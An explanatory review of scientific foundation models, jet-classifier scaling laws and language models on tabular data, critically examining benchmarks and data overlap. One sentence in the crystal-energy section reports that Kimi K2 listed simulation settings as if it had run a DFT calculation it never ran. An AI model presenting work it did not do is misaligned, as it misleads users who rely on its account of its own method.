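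About two thirds of BigBang-Proton's 341 billion bytes of pretraining data was general text. Stock prices made up 18%, genomes 8% and jets 6%, while crystals accounted for less than 0.2% and sensor readings for less than 0.1%. The developers expect the text to help the model with numerical data by supplying scientific theory. The model's results on language tests give little support for this, since it scored 25% to 26% on four tests where guessing gives about 25%, and 51% on one where guessing gives 50%.

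After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the model solved all the additions and 98% of the subtractions in a test with numbers of up to 50 digits, and 90% of the multiplications with numbers of up to 12 digits. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 scored below 20% on all three, but they had not had the same fine-tuning, so the test does not show how much of the gap comes from reading bytes.

### The energy of a crystal

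Formation energy is the energy difference between a crystal and the pure elements it consists of. Researchers use it to judge whether a proposed material would be stable or break down into other compounds. They normally calculate it with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical method that takes a lot of computing time for large cells, so a fast and accurate substitute is useful.

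BigBang-Proton had a mean absolute error of 0.043 electronvolts (eV) per atom. Its developers rank this 11th on the leaderboard of Matbench, a set of 13 prediction tasks for materials. The leading specialised models are graph networks like ParticleNet, but with atoms instead of particles.

| Model | Mean absolute error (eV per atom) |
|---|---|
| coGN | 0.017 |
| ALIGNN | 0.022 |
| SchNet | 0.022 |
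| BigBang-Proton | 0.043 |
| MODNet | 0.045 |
| CrabNet | 0.086 |
| AMMExpress | 0.117 |

BigBang-Proton's error is 2.5 times coGN's and about twice ALIGNN's. The difference matters most for borderline crystals, since the energies of competing phases often differ by only a few hundredths of an electronvolt per atom. If a crystal is more stable than its closest competing phase by 0.03 eV per atom, an error of 0.043 can make it appear less stable, while an error of 0.017 usually will not. BigBang-Proton could be used to discard clearly unstable candidates from a long list, but more of the remaining candidates would need DFT calculations than with coGN or ALIGNN.

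The result is still impressive for a network that writes out digits. CrabNet uses only the chemical composition, so halving its error suggests that BigBang-Proton also learned something from the arrangement of the atoms. The report also compares BigBang-Proton with MatterChat, a language model connected to a graph network. MatterChat's error of 0.121 eV per atom is a root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes and is never smaller than the mean absolute error, so it is not directly comparable with BigBang-Proton's mean absolute error.

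### Whether the test crystals were in the training data

BigBang-Proton's training data on crystals came from MPtrj, a collection of DFT calculations for 145,923 compounds from the Materials Project, a public database. Matbench's formation-energy task contains about 132,000 crystals from the same database, so most of the test crystals and their energies are probably in MPtrj too. The BigBang-Proton report does not mention removing them. It also does not state whether the 0.043 comes from Matbench's own split into training and test crystals, which every model on the leaderboard must use, or from a split of MPtrj.

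MPtrj would have to be divided into training and test sets by compound. It holds 1.58 million atomic configurations, about 11 for each compound, because it records the steps by which a simulation moves the atoms into their final positions. If the developers divided it at random by configuration, nearly every test crystal would have close copies in the training data.

Either kind of overlap would make the reported error lower than the error on new crystals, so the true gap to coGN may be wider than a factor of 2.5. If BigBang-Proton trained on the whole collection, it also had more data than the specialised networks, which Matbench restricts to four fifths of its crystals in each round of testing. The data multiple for matching coGN would then be above 1, but we can't tell how far above from a single error figure.

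A separate benchmark, Matbench Discovery, already provides a suitable test. Developers can train their models on MPtrj and test them on the WBM dataset, 257,487 structures made by replacing atoms in known crystals with chemically similar ones. The BigBang-Proton developers name WBM as their test of new materials, but they present only one example, a crystal with 90 atoms in its cell that the model correctly classed as stable. An error rate over the whole dataset would be much more informative.

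### Why the chat models' errors are so large

The developers also asked general language models for the energies of 110 crystals, without giving any examples. They report mean errors of 29 eV for GPT-5, 45 for Grok 4, 57 for Claude Sonnet 4, 66 for DeepSeek-R1 and 517 for Kimi K2. GPT-5's error looks almost 700 times as large as BigBang-Proton's 0.043.

Much of this difference comes from comparing two different quantities. In the published transcripts, the chat models estimate the total energy of the unit cell, while BigBang-Proton's figure is for formation energy per atom. MPtrj cells contain 31 atoms on average, so BigBang-Proton's error of 0.043 eV per atom adds up to about 1.3 eV per cell. On that scale, GPT-5's error would be about 22 times as large.

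This correction assumes that the developers compared the chat models' answers with the true total energies. If they used formation energies per atom, the errors would be meaningless. The 90-atom crystal has a total energy of about −5.6 eV per atom. At that value, an average cell would have a total energy of roughly −170 eV, so even a correct answer would appear wrong by well over 100 eV. The reported errors fit a comparison with total energies better. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, assigned each element a fixed energy of between −2 and −5.5 eV per atom and added them up, which should give a total that is wrong by tens of electronvolts.

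Dividing GPT-5's error by 31 atoms gives about 0.9 eV per atom, though this is approximate because the cells vary in size. A model that predicted the average energy per atom for every crystal would be off by 1.48 eV per atom, so GPT-5 seems to have captured roughly how energy depends on composition. Kimi K2's error is about 17 eV per atom, which is too large to be explained by confusing energy per cell with energy per atom. Its answer began with a list of simulation settings, as if it had run a DFT calculation, but nothing in the transcript suggests that it did.

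Total energies also depend on the zero point used by the simulation software, and much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning went into choosing a zero point. A few solved examples would have made the convention clear, and Ostarkov and colleagues provided 60 in their tests on molecules. The crystal test shows that chat models cannot replace DFT from general knowledge alone, but it does not measure how well they predict energies when given examples.

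### Lake water

To predict water quality, the developers fine-tuned BigBang-Proton on sensor readings from a single position in Wuli Lake in Wuxi, China. The sensors recorded values every 30 seconds for two years, or about 2 million readings if there were no gaps. The model used five consecutive readings of quantities such as nitrogen, phosphorus, turbidity and temperature to predict the future concentration of chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates how much algae the water contains. The developers used four fifths of the data for training and the rest for testing.

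The mean error was 0.58 micrograms per litre, or 9.8% of the true value. The report compares this with errors of 1.85 and 0.998 micrograms per litre from earlier specialised models and concludes that BigBang-Proton surpasses them. But those figures come from other studies with different data. The model with the error of 1.85 learned to estimate the amount of algae from satellite observations, which is a different problem from continuing a series whose latest values are known.

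Repeating the last measured value would be a more useful baseline. Chlorophyll changes little in 30 seconds, so if the model predicts only the next reading, this baseline might do just as well. The report does not state how far ahead the model predicts, or whether the test data come from the end of the two years or from randomly chosen moments. If the moments were chosen randomly, the model may have trained on readings taken seconds before and after each test value. Without these details or a specialised model trained on the same readings, the 0.58 gives no information about the data multiple.

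### Genomes

The genome results allow a closer comparison with Evo, a domain foundation model with 7 billion weights trained on DNA from bacteria, other microbes and their viruses. Both models learn by predicting the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T). BigBang-Proton was trained on about 110 billion nucleotides, 27.3 billion in pretraining and 82.8 billion in fine-tuning, compared with 300 billion for Evo.

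The models are compared on perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would match a model's average uncertainty. Lower is better, and random guessing among four letters gives 4. BigBang-Proton reached 2.8 and Evo 3.1. If both figures belonged to the fully trained models, BigBang-Proton would have needed little more than a third of Evo's data to do better.

The figures for computation cast doubt on this. The report gives both perplexities at 7 × 10^19 operations. By a standard estimate, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so

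BigBang-Proton: 6 × (1.5 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^11) ≈ 10^21

Evo: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22

These are about 14 and 180 times the stated amount. Either the perplexities come from much smaller training runs or the operation counts are wrong, so these figures do not show that there was a saving in data.

The comparison with ordinary language models has a different flaw, which is that the perplexities are probably not in the same unit. After fine-tuning on 3 billion genome tokens, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had perplexities of 6.23 and 6.89, worse than the 4 expected from random guessing among four letters. This is probably because their tokens contain several letters each, so there are many more than four options at each step. If a token held two letters on average, a perplexity of 6.23 per token would be about 2.5 per letter (the square root), which is better than BigBang-Proton's.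 The developers would need to convert all the results to the same unit before blaming the tokeniser.

They also tested whether the model could predict the effects of changes in a sequence. The scores are Spearman correlations, which measure how well the predicted ranking of the effects matches the measured ranking. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | BigBang-Proton | Evo's best score | Evo's average |
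|---|---|---|---|
| Function of mutated proteins | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.45 over six datasets |
| Function of mutated RNA | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.25 over seven datasets |
| Gene activity from promoter DNA | 0.72 | 0.68 | not given |

BigBang-Proton had an important advantage here because its developers fine-tuned it on measured results from each kind of experiment, while Evo's RNA scores come from a test without such training. BigBang-Proton's protein and RNA scores also cover only one dataset each, and the report does not give Evo's score on either. A small network trained on the same measurements would be a fairer comparison, and it might do well without pretraining.

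### Whether learning several sciences together helped

The developers suggest that BigBang-Proton outperforms Evo partly because it also learned from other sciences. Quantum mechanics governs both crystals and biological molecules, so patterns learned from one might help with the other. They call this a hypothesis, and none of their experiments test it. To isolate the effect, they would have to train the same network on genomes alone, with the same number of nucleotides, and compare the two versions.

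The report shows that the average training error fell smoothly while the network learned from all the datasets at once. This suggests that the mixture did not disrupt training, but the average can improve even if mixing does not improve accuracy on one small dataset or makes it worse. Crystals were such a small part of the mixture that their error would hardly affect the average.

The closest thing to a single-task comparison is with BBT-Neutron, which was trained only on jets and classified them about as well. This gives no evidence that training on the other sciences helped, but the two networks differ too much for the comparison to rule out a benefit.

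### Larger scientific language models in 2026

Two larger models from the Shanghai AI Laboratory provide newer evidence. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SciReasoner, a version of the language model Qwen trained further on proteins, molecules and crystals. Separate encoders convert each structure into special tokens rather than relying on plain text. For a crystal, these tokens describe its symmetry and which atoms are connected, including connections to neighbouring cells.

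SciReasoner achieved the best results on 67 of 86 benchmarks, many of which involve classification, text or molecular design. Ten involve predicting properties of materials, including formation energy, electronic band gap and how much carbon dioxide a porous material can absorb. SciReasoner beat CGCNN, an early graph network for crystals, on all ten, and LLM-Prop, a language model adapted to crystals, on most of the numerical properties. The comparison does not include coGN or ALIGNN, so it does not show whether SciReasoner matches the best specialised networks.

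Its predicted formation energies account for 89.5% of the variance in the true values (R² = 0.895). The root-mean-square error is therefore about a third of the standard deviation across crystals (√0.105 ≈ 0.32). If that standard deviation were 1 eV per atom, the error would be around 0.3 eV per atom, far too large to determine whether a borderline crystal is stable. A few very bad predictions could account for much of this error, so the error on most crystals may be considerably smaller.

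Tang and colleagues also tested the model without its structural input, and it became less accurate on materials, proteins and molecules. It overestimated one material's pore size almost tenfold. SciReasoner's success therefore depends partly on encoders that specialists designed for each type of structure, and it is less task-agnostic than BigBang-Proton.

*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a model with a trillion weights and argues that a sufficiently large generalist can beat a specialised model trained on the same data. As evidence, it reports results on 21 DNA, RNA and protein tasks, where Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 and the specialised model, Biology-Instruction, averaged 39.2. Intern-S1-Pro did better on 17 of the tasks, including all nine that involve predicting a measured quantity, such as a protein's stability or the efficiency of a gene-silencing RNA.

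Two tasks contribute almost half of the total lead. On protein fluorescence, the scores were 78.1 and, for Biology-Instruction, 2.6. On enzyme classification, they were 72.7 and 19.8. Without these two tasks, the average lead falls from 13.2 points to 7.8. A score of 2.6 suggests that Biology-Instruction had barely learned to predict fluorescence, so beating it on that task is weak evidence against specialised models in general.

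The two models trained on the same biological data, although Intern-S1-Pro's developers rewrote it in more fluent language. Intern-S1-Pro is also much larger and had trained on 6 trillion additional tokens of text and images. It was built from an earlier model that, according to *Intern-S1* (2025), had already trained on more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data. Any of these differences could explain the lead. Fine-tuning the same trillion-weight model on the biology data alone would show whether training on the other subjects alongside it made a difference.

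Biology-Instruction is also a language model. It was trained on biological sequences and was not designed for any one of the 21 tasks. Tang and colleagues seem to use it as a specialised baseline too, since two of their RNA baseline scores, 0.59 and 0.74, match its scores in *Intern-S1-Pro*. These results compare a large language model with a smaller, more specialised one, not with the purpose-built networks that many scientists would use instead.

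For other numerical data, *Intern-S1-Pro* compares the model only with general chat models. It scored 72.8 on Matbench, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 64.9 and GPT-5.2 at 53.6, but this is a combined score that cannot be converted into an error in electronvolts. On nine scientific time-series tasks, using data such as recordings of brain activity and animal sounds, it also beat every chat model tested, by 1.5 to more than 70 points. Its developers added a dedicated encoder for these signals because they found that writing measurements as text usually loses numerical precision. BigBang-Proton's developers made the opposite choice, and nobody has yet compared the two approaches on the same data.

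## How jet classifiers improve from thousands to billions of examples

BBT-Neutron came close to two specialised networks after training on millions of jets, but specialised networks also improve with more data. Since 2023, physicists have measured how jet classifiers improve on training sets of a hundred to several billion jets. Most of these classifiers are specialised, but a few are plain transformers with almost no built-in physics. Physicists trained these transformers only on jets, either from scratch or by pretraining on a large mixed collection, so the results do not show whether training on text helps.

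### Six classifiers whose ranking kept changing

A top quark decays into three lighter quarks, each of which produces a spray of particles. If the top quark moves fast enough, the sprays overlap and look like one wide jet with three dense regions. Jets from light quarks and gluons usually have only one such region, and they are far more common, so physicists need a reliable way to pick out the top-quark jets. Batson and Kahn (2023), in *Scaling Laws in Jet Classification*, trained six classifiers for this purpose on samples from a public set of 1.2 million simulated jets.

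The researchers described the jets in three ways. Energy flow polynomials are 313 numbers that summarise how a jet's energy is spread over different angles. The energy mover's distance is the least work needed to rearrange one jet's energy into the pattern of another. Transport coordinates come from a related but faster method that turns each jet into a list of numbers. Three of the classifiers found the most similar training jets (typically about 50) and chose the most common class among them. The others were two small neural networks and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

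| Classifier | Scaling exponent | Drop in loss with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, energy mover's distance | 0.105 | 21% |
| Neural network, transport coordinates | 0.101 | 21% |
| Nearest neighbours, transport coordinates | 0.078 | 16% |
| Neural network, energy flow polynomials | 0.064 | 14% |
| Logistic regression, energy flow polynomials | 0.063 | 14% |
| Nearest neighbours, energy flow polynomials | 0.037 | 8% |

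The ranking of the classifiers changed five times as the training set grew. With 1,000 jets, the nearest-neighbour classifier using energy flow polynomials ranked second, and the one using the energy mover's distance ranked last. By 30,000 jets the two performed almost equally well and the second was improving much faster, so a comparison at 1,000 jets alone would have favoured the method that gains least from more data.

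The neural network with energy flow polynomials did best at every training set size, so the ranking changed only below first place. Batson and Kahn expect that the neural network with transport coordinates could overtake it on a larger training set, but the reason depends on how the losses are fitted. If the loss can fall to zero, as the table assumes, the transport network has the higher exponent. If each network has its own floor, the transport network has a lower exponent (0.19 against 0.31) but also a lower floor (0.13 against 0.19). Determining which description is right would require measurements on more jets.

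None of the six is a generalist, so these exponents cannot give a data multiple for one. However, comparing a generalist with a specialised network at a single size carries the same risk.

### How much data it takes to halve the error

*Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging* (Vigl, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) measures how a plain transformer's performance on JetClass improves. A boosted jet comes from a heavy particle that moves so fast that its decay products merge into one jet. The transformer resembles Particle Transformer but leaves out the pairwise masses and angles. JetClass is a public collection with 100 million simulated training jets in ten classes: nine for different decays of top quarks and of W, Z and Higgs bosons, and one for ordinary jets.

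They trained networks of many sizes on many amounts of data, with a single pass over the jets each time, and fitted one formula to all the results:

loss = 0.32 + 11.27 / N^0.44 + 7.22 / D^0.22

This is the usual learning curve, with D as the number of jets and an extra term for the number of weights, N. To halve the third term, D^0.22 has to double, which means multiplying D by

2^(1/0.22) ≈ 23.

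For a very large network, the second term is negligible. With all 100 million jets, the third term is 0.125 and the loss is 0.445. Halving the third term would take about 2.3 billion jets, 23 times as many, and would lower the loss to 0.383, an improvement of only 14%. Given the uncertainty in the exponent (0.21 to 0.23), the required increase in jets could be anywhere from 20 to 27 times. A network of ordinary size would also need about 4.8 times as many weights to halve the second term, so halving both terms would take about 110 times as much computation.

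If a generalist's error above the floor were 10% higher than a specialised network's, and both scaled with an exponent of 0.22, the generalist would need about 1.5 times as many jets (1.1^(1/0.22)) to match it.

Physicists often train for several passes over the same jets because simulating new ones takes a lot of computation. Vigl and colleagues found that repeated passes left the exponent unchanged but lowered the constant in the third term from 7.22 to 5.79. This has the same effect as having (7.22/5.79)^(1/0.22) ≈ 2.7 times as much data, but reaching a given loss this way takes roughly ten times as much computation. The gain is limited because a large enough network eventually starts to memorise the jets.

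The floor depends strongly on the information the network receives about each particle. It was 0.32 with all 21 attributes and 0.74 with only the direction and momentum of up to 40 particles per jet, while the exponent stayed almost the same. According to the fits, a network with all the attributes reaches a loss of 0.74 after about 150,000 jets, and a network with only directions and momenta never gets below it. A general-purpose model that receives less information than a specialised one can therefore remain less accurate however many jets it trains on.

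Part of the floor may come from the simulation. JetClass uses a simplified model of the detector, and Vigl and colleagues note that performance levels off sooner on JetClass than on jets from a full detector simulation.

### Several billion jets at ATLAS

The ATLAS Collaboration, which operates one of the large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, published such a full-simulation study, *Carpe Datum*, in January 2026. The study covered flavour tagging, mainly of b and c jets. The network is built around a transformer, but it is specialised. Its inputs include detailed measurements of each particle track, and it learns several related tasks alongside flavour tagging.

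ATLAS trains its current jet classifiers on about 300 million jets. CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* reports that a scaling study used up to 7.7 billion, and that accuracy kept improving with no sign of levelling off. The collaboration fitted a scaling law and then tested it by training a classifier with 86 million weights on the full dataset. Vigl (2026), a contributor to the study, reports in the seminar *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics* that this training took about 4 × 10^20 operations on 160 graphics processors (GPUs), and shows that the result agreed with the prediction.

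If the law continues to hold, performance would still be improving at 100 billion or even a trillion jets, but a trillion is 130 times the largest dataset tested. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (October 2026), a guide to scaling studies in high-energy physics (HEP), shows the risk of such extrapolation using an artificial problem whose lowest possible loss is known exactly. The loss followed a power law until it was very close to that minimum, and nothing in the earlier measurements indicated where the improvement would stop. The ATLAS results therefore show that 7.7 billion jets are not enough to reach the best possible performance, but not how much further improvement is possible.

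All the jets were simulated. Before using a tagger on real collisions, physicists calibrate it to correct for differences between the simulation and the detector. CERN leaves open whether the predicted gains will remain after calibration.

These results would be hard for a general-purpose model to match. BBT-Neutron and BigBang-Proton trained on 11 million labelled jets, equivalent to 0.14% of the ATLAS dataset. The tasks differ, so the accuracies are not comparable, but matching a specialised network at 11 million jets is weak evidence that a general-purpose model could match one trained on 7.7 billion.

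### Tuning each design before comparing it

*How to scale your HEP ML models* also shows that the best learning rate and batch size change with the amount of data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of jets per update. Both have a large effect on training. If researchers tune them at only one dataset size, the runs at other sizes do worse than they should, and the fitted exponent reflects the poor settings as well as the amount of data.

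To separate the two, the team trained 2,938 networks on a public ATLAS collection of about 11 billion jets, using 97,000 GPU-hours. They worked out how the best settings change with scale and used the predicted settings for every later run. This changed one of the main conclusions of *Carpe Datum*, that a laboratory with 100 times more computation should use 63 times more jets but only 1.6 times more weights. With tuned settings and more data, the best division was close to ten times more of each, as in language models. Vigl and colleagues' JetClass fit falls in between, at about 22 times the jets and 5 times the weights. They used the same learning rate and batch size for every network, so these ratios might also change with tuning.

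Small datasets can also mislead. On the ATLAS jets, even a tiny network with about 10,000 weights kept improving steeply until it had trained on a few hundred million jets. Up to that point, lack of data limited every network, so the results showed little about which would do best at a larger scale. The threshold depends on the task, and was only about 100,000 jets in a simpler test that used compressed descriptions of jets. A physicist with only 50,000 jets can still use a comparison at that size to choose a classifier, but the ranking may not hold for a billion.

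The number of passes over the training data also needs tuning. A network with 31.5 million weights did best with 5 passes over 10 million jets but with 17 passes over a billion. If BBT-Neutron's developers used 30 passes for every dataset, the model may have been at a disadvantage at some dataset sizes.

The guide recommends limiting one resource, such as computation or the number of different jets, and finding the best size and settings for each design within that limit. The ranking of designs can depend on which resource is limited. A design that needs a lot of computation per jet may do best when jets are scarce and worst when computation is scarce. The data multiple covers only the case where jets are scarce.

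Besides the type of quark, a simulation records details such as where each track began and which tracks share an origin. In one of the guide's own comparisons, training the network to predict these details as well as the jet's flavour lowered the flavour-tagging loss for the same number of jets. Each jet took about 40% longer to process, but the extra tasks still helped when both versions had the same computing budget. A specialised design can therefore need less data by learning more from each simulated jet, and a general-purpose model could use the same method without changing its architecture.

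*Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers* (2026) compares a specialised architecture with a general one, which the guide does not do. It tests transformers that respect Lorentz symmetry, the principle that the laws of physics are the same for observers moving at different constant velocities. With equal amounts of data, these networks did better than plain transformers on boosted jets, but there was little or no difference on jet flavour tagging.

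The plain transformer had the highest exponent on JetClass, 0.70, but only because it quickly reached a plateau at a relatively high loss. This is about three times the 0.22 that Vigl and colleagues found for a plain transformer on the same collection. The difference may arise because a fit that treats the plateau of a fixed-size network as the loss floor gives a larger exponent. Comparing exponents from different studies therefore also requires comparing their loss floors and ranges of network sizes.

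### Pretraining on a billion jets

Particle physicists have also built domain foundation models for jets. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) pretrained ParticleViT on OmniLearned, a collection of about 1.06 billion jets from seven datasets. ParticleViT is a generic transformer with one token per particle and no position encoding, pairwise terms or Lorentz symmetry. During pretraining, it learned to sort jets into 210 classes, most of which describe the physical process or the type of quark that produced the jet.

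To adapt the model to a new task, they replaced the layer that produces the 210 scores with an untrained layer for two classes and continued training the whole network. One task, separating top-quark jets from ordinary ones, had 1.2 million labelled training jets. The other, separating quark jets from gluon jets, had 1.6 million. Fine-tuning took 40,000 updates of 512 jets each, or about 17 passes over the top-quark data.

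Among 141 pretrained networks of different sizes and amounts of training, the lower a network's loss at the end of pretraining, the better it did on both tasks after fine-tuning. A laboratory can therefore judge a pretraining run without repeating every later experiment. The test datasets were not part of pretraining, but the 210 pretraining classes already include top-quark, quark and gluon jets, so the relationship might be weaker for a less similar task.

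Uslu and colleagues also used small training runs to predict the pretraining loss of five larger networks, the largest of which took over 100 times more computation than any of the small runs. Every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss. The five losses ranged only from 0.758 to 0.786, so even a constant guess of 0.772 would have been within 2% of each. But the predictions also put the losses in the right order, and four of the five were within 0.4%.

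The fitted data exponent was only 0.059. If the loss floor is zero, as the best fit implies, halving the loss would take about 120,000 times more jets. But the measurements are also compatible with a floor of up to 0.2 and an exponent of up to 0.09. At those upper values, halving the part of the loss above the floor would take roughly 2,200 times more jets. Either increase would require a dataset far larger than is practical, and the estimate depends heavily on the floor, which nobody has measured.

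### What pretraining saves in labelled jets

The table gives the background rejection for top-quark jets, mostly from results that Uslu and colleagues collected from earlier work. A higher rejection is better. A rejection of 413 means the network wrongly accepts one in 413 ordinary jets when it accepts half of the top-quark jets.

| Network | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
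| Particle Transformer | 413 | 691 |
| MIParT, a variant with more pairwise terms | 505 | 640 |
| L-GATr, with Lorentz symmetry | 540 | 651 |
| OmniLearned model, with built-in physics | not given | 688 |
| ParticleViT, a generic transformer | not given | 651 |

Pretraining reduced Particle Transformer's false acceptances by 40%. Among networks trained from scratch, the rejection of L-GATr, which has built-in symmetry, was 31% higher than Particle Transformer's, but after pretraining Particle Transformer's was 6% higher. This suggests that pretraining can provide some of the same benefit as built-in symmetry, although the groups did not all use the same pretraining data or procedures.

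The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because both models trained on the same billion jets. The model with built-in physics, which shares its name with the collection, had a rejection about 6% higher than ParticleViT's, and 16% higher under a stricter selection that accepts only 30% of the top-quark jets. The two performed equally well on quark and gluon jets. Uslu and colleagues reported ParticleViT's best test result during fine-tuning, which slightly overstates its performance, so the true gap on top-quark jets may be a little larger. Even so, a generic transformer can come close to a specialised one when both are pretrained on a billion jets.

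Pretraining raised Particle Transformer's rejection on quark and gluon jets only from 41.3 to 42.4. Batson and Kahn point out that many quark and gluon jets are impossible to tell apart even in principle, so there is less room for improvement.

Uslu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Particle Transformer only on the full training sets, so these results do not show how many labelled jets pretraining saves. With 1.2 million labelled jets, the pretrained network did better than the same network trained from scratch. It would therefore need fewer to match that network, but the number could be 600,000 or 6,000. Finding out would require fine-tuning it on smaller and smaller samples until its rejection fell to 413, the value for the network trained from scratch.

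The pretraining jets also had labels, since ParticleViT learned by classifying them. There were almost 900 times as many pretraining jets as labelled jets in the top-quark task. This kind of pretraining therefore reduces the number of labelled jets a group needs only if the group can download the pretrained model.

### Learning from jets without labels

OmniJet-α learns without labels by treating jets much as a language model treats text. It converts each particle into a token from a fixed vocabulary and learns to predict the next particle in the jet. After training, it can generate new jets, which could replace some slow simulations, and it can also be a starting point for classification. Amram, Faroughy and colleagues studied how it scales in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026). They used about 180 million jets from real collisions recorded by CMS, another large detector at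 the collider.

Larger networks predicted the next particle better, and the improvement followed a regular pattern, as it does in language models. The effect of more data was harder to interpret, because the loss levelled off sooner than it does for text. Jets develop partly at random, so the networks may have learned nearly everything predictable about the next particle. Alternatively, the vocabulary may be too coarse to preserve useful detail. The loss alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and a lower loss does not guarantee more realistic jets. Amram and colleagues therefore also measured how closely the distribution of generated jets matched that of real jets.

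In a separate study, Uslu and Nachman, with Kevin Greif and Daniel Whiteson, examined the mix of jets used for pretraining. Uslu and colleagues summarise that study as showing that the mix changes the trade-off between a larger network and a larger dataset. Developers could therefore choose a mix that suits whichever they can increase more easily. The mix may also partly explain why, in ParticleViT's fit, a hundredfold increase in computation goes mostly to data, with 38 times more jets but only 2.6 times more weights.

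## Tables of numbers: language models, tabular foundation models and boosted trees

Many scientific datasets are plain tables. Each row is a sample, such as a compound or a patient, and each column is a quantity, one of which is to be predicted from the others. The order of the rows has no meaning, and neighbouring columns may be unrelated. Designers of jet classifiers can build in what they know about particles, but a plain table gives a specialised network little structure to exploit, and for about two decades the leading method was gradient-boosted trees rather than neural networks. Two kinds of general-purpose model now compete with these trees: language models that receive the table in their prompt, and tabular foundation models pretrained on millions of other tables.

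### Gradient-boosted trees

A decision tree sorts rows using yes-or-no questions about single columns, such as whether a compound has more than three nitrogen atoms. All the rows that end up in the same place get the same prediction. One tree is crude, so gradient boosting adds up hundreds of them and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones:

F_m(x) = F_{m−1}(x) + η · h_m(x)

F_m(x) is the prediction for row x after m trees, h_m is the newest tree, and η is a small fraction that limits each tree's influence. Suppose the true value is 300, the prediction so far is 280 and η is 0.1. If the next tree estimates the error at 15, the prediction rises by 1.5 to 281.5, leaving an error of 18.5 for later trees to reduce.

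Boosted trees split data only by whether a value is above a threshold, so it doesn't matter whether a column is in grams or kilograms. They also cope well with useless columns, because they rarely split on them. Their main weakness on small datasets is that they learn every new table from scratch.

XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the most widely used versions of boosted trees. Their accuracy depends on settings such as tree depth, so benchmarks usually include a "tuned and ensembled" version, which takes a weighted average of models trained with many different settings (200 in one major benchmark). Random forests are a simpler related method that averages many independently grown trees.

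### A language model with the whole table in its prompt

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables as plain text. Each prompt contained labelled training rows and unlabelled test rows, and the model had to classify every test row in one response, without tools or code. Garnelo works for Fundamental, which makes a competing tabular model, Nexus, and so benefits if language models do badly.

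The pair started with 19 datasets, 17 of them classic public ones that appear in many textbooks and code repositories. To find out which datasets Claude had already learned, they removed every row of one class from the training examples and tested it on those rows. A method that learns only from the examples it is given cannot predict the missing label and scores zero, as all eight conventional methods did. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for the iris and breast cancer datasets, and to a large extent for two others.

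This does not quite prove memorisation, because a language model could also notice that the test rows look unlike all the training rows and fill in the class number missing from the sequence. That would be easiest on datasets with clearly separate classes, such as iris. Leaving such datasets out is the cautious choice in either case. On the 11 datasets in the main experiments, Claude classified 64% of the rows correctly. On average, its accuracy was only 42% of the way from that of always guessing the most common class to that of the best conventional method.

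Garnelo and Czarnecki then tested four common explanations for this, one of which is that the classes overlap too much. They shifted one class away from the other in steps until the two no longer overlapped along the line between their centres. The conventional methods then succeeded, but Claude's accuracy was still only about 40% of the way from guessing to full accuracy.

Claude can read a wide table written out row by row. When the correct answer was added to the table as an extra column, among up to 60 others, Claude found that column and copied it with almost no errors. Trouble picking out columns in this format is therefore an unlikely cause, and so is the length of the prompt.

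Rounding every number to one, four or eight decimal places made no difference either. This is some evidence against the claim by BBT-Neutron's developers that the way language models split numbers into tokens is a main reason for their poor results on numerical data. Shorter numbers can be split in fewer ways, so rounding should have helped if splitting were the main problem. The test is indirect, though, because the tokeniser stayed the same.

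The fourth explanation is that the model has to classify too many rows at once. But splitting the test rows into halves or quarters, with a separate prompt for each part, lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Accuracy falls as columns are added

The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced the columns of each dataset with random mixtures of them:

z = R · x

Here x is a row with D original values, R is a table of random weights, and z is the new row with d values, each a weighted sum of all the original values. In the experiment, d ranged from 1 to D. A larger d preserves more of the original information. As d grew, the eight conventional methods stayed level or improved, but Claude got worse. With 16 or more columns, Claude did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class.

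A second version of the experiment is more convincing because the added columns contain no new information. It starts from 20 artificial two-column patterns, such as spirals and checkerboards, and expands them to as many as 64 columns. Each new column combines the original two numbers. For the point (3, 1), one new column might contain 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The conventional methods again stayed level or improved, while Claude's accuracy fell quickly.

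All these results are consistent with a model that can look up a value in any column but cannot combine many columns into one decision. Moving the classes apart did not help much because the direction that separates them is a combination of all the columns.

With two columns, Claude's predictions closely resembled those of methods that classify a point by its distance from labelled points. A Gaussian process, which gives nearby training points the most influence, made the same prediction as Claude at 91.6% of the points on a grid, and copying the label of the nearest training point did so at 91.0%. The predictions of a second language model, Qwen3-235B, were also closest to those of distance-based methods.

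On the real datasets, which have more columns, none of 252 versions of conventional methods matched more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions, about the same as the share of rows Claude classified correctly. Garnelo and Czarnecki also tested whether Claude behaves like a conventional method that guesses more often as columns are added, but allowing for such guessing raised the agreement by at most 0.64 percentage points. The cause of the decline is still unknown.

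The model's explanations did not help to find it. When prompted to state its rule for each of the 20 two-column patterns, the model gave a rule that fitted the data for only six of them.

The column experiments used only one language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so a newer model may do better. Cost is a more lasting limit. A table with 100,000 rows and 20 columns has 2 million values, which Garnelo and Czarnecki estimate at 16 million tokens. That is far more than the million tokens Claude can accept, and at $5 per million tokens, a single attempt would cost $80.

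### Where language models save labelled data

Random mixtures of columns have no names or meaning, so a language model cannot apply anything it learned from text. It is more likely to do well when there are few examples and the columns are meaningful.

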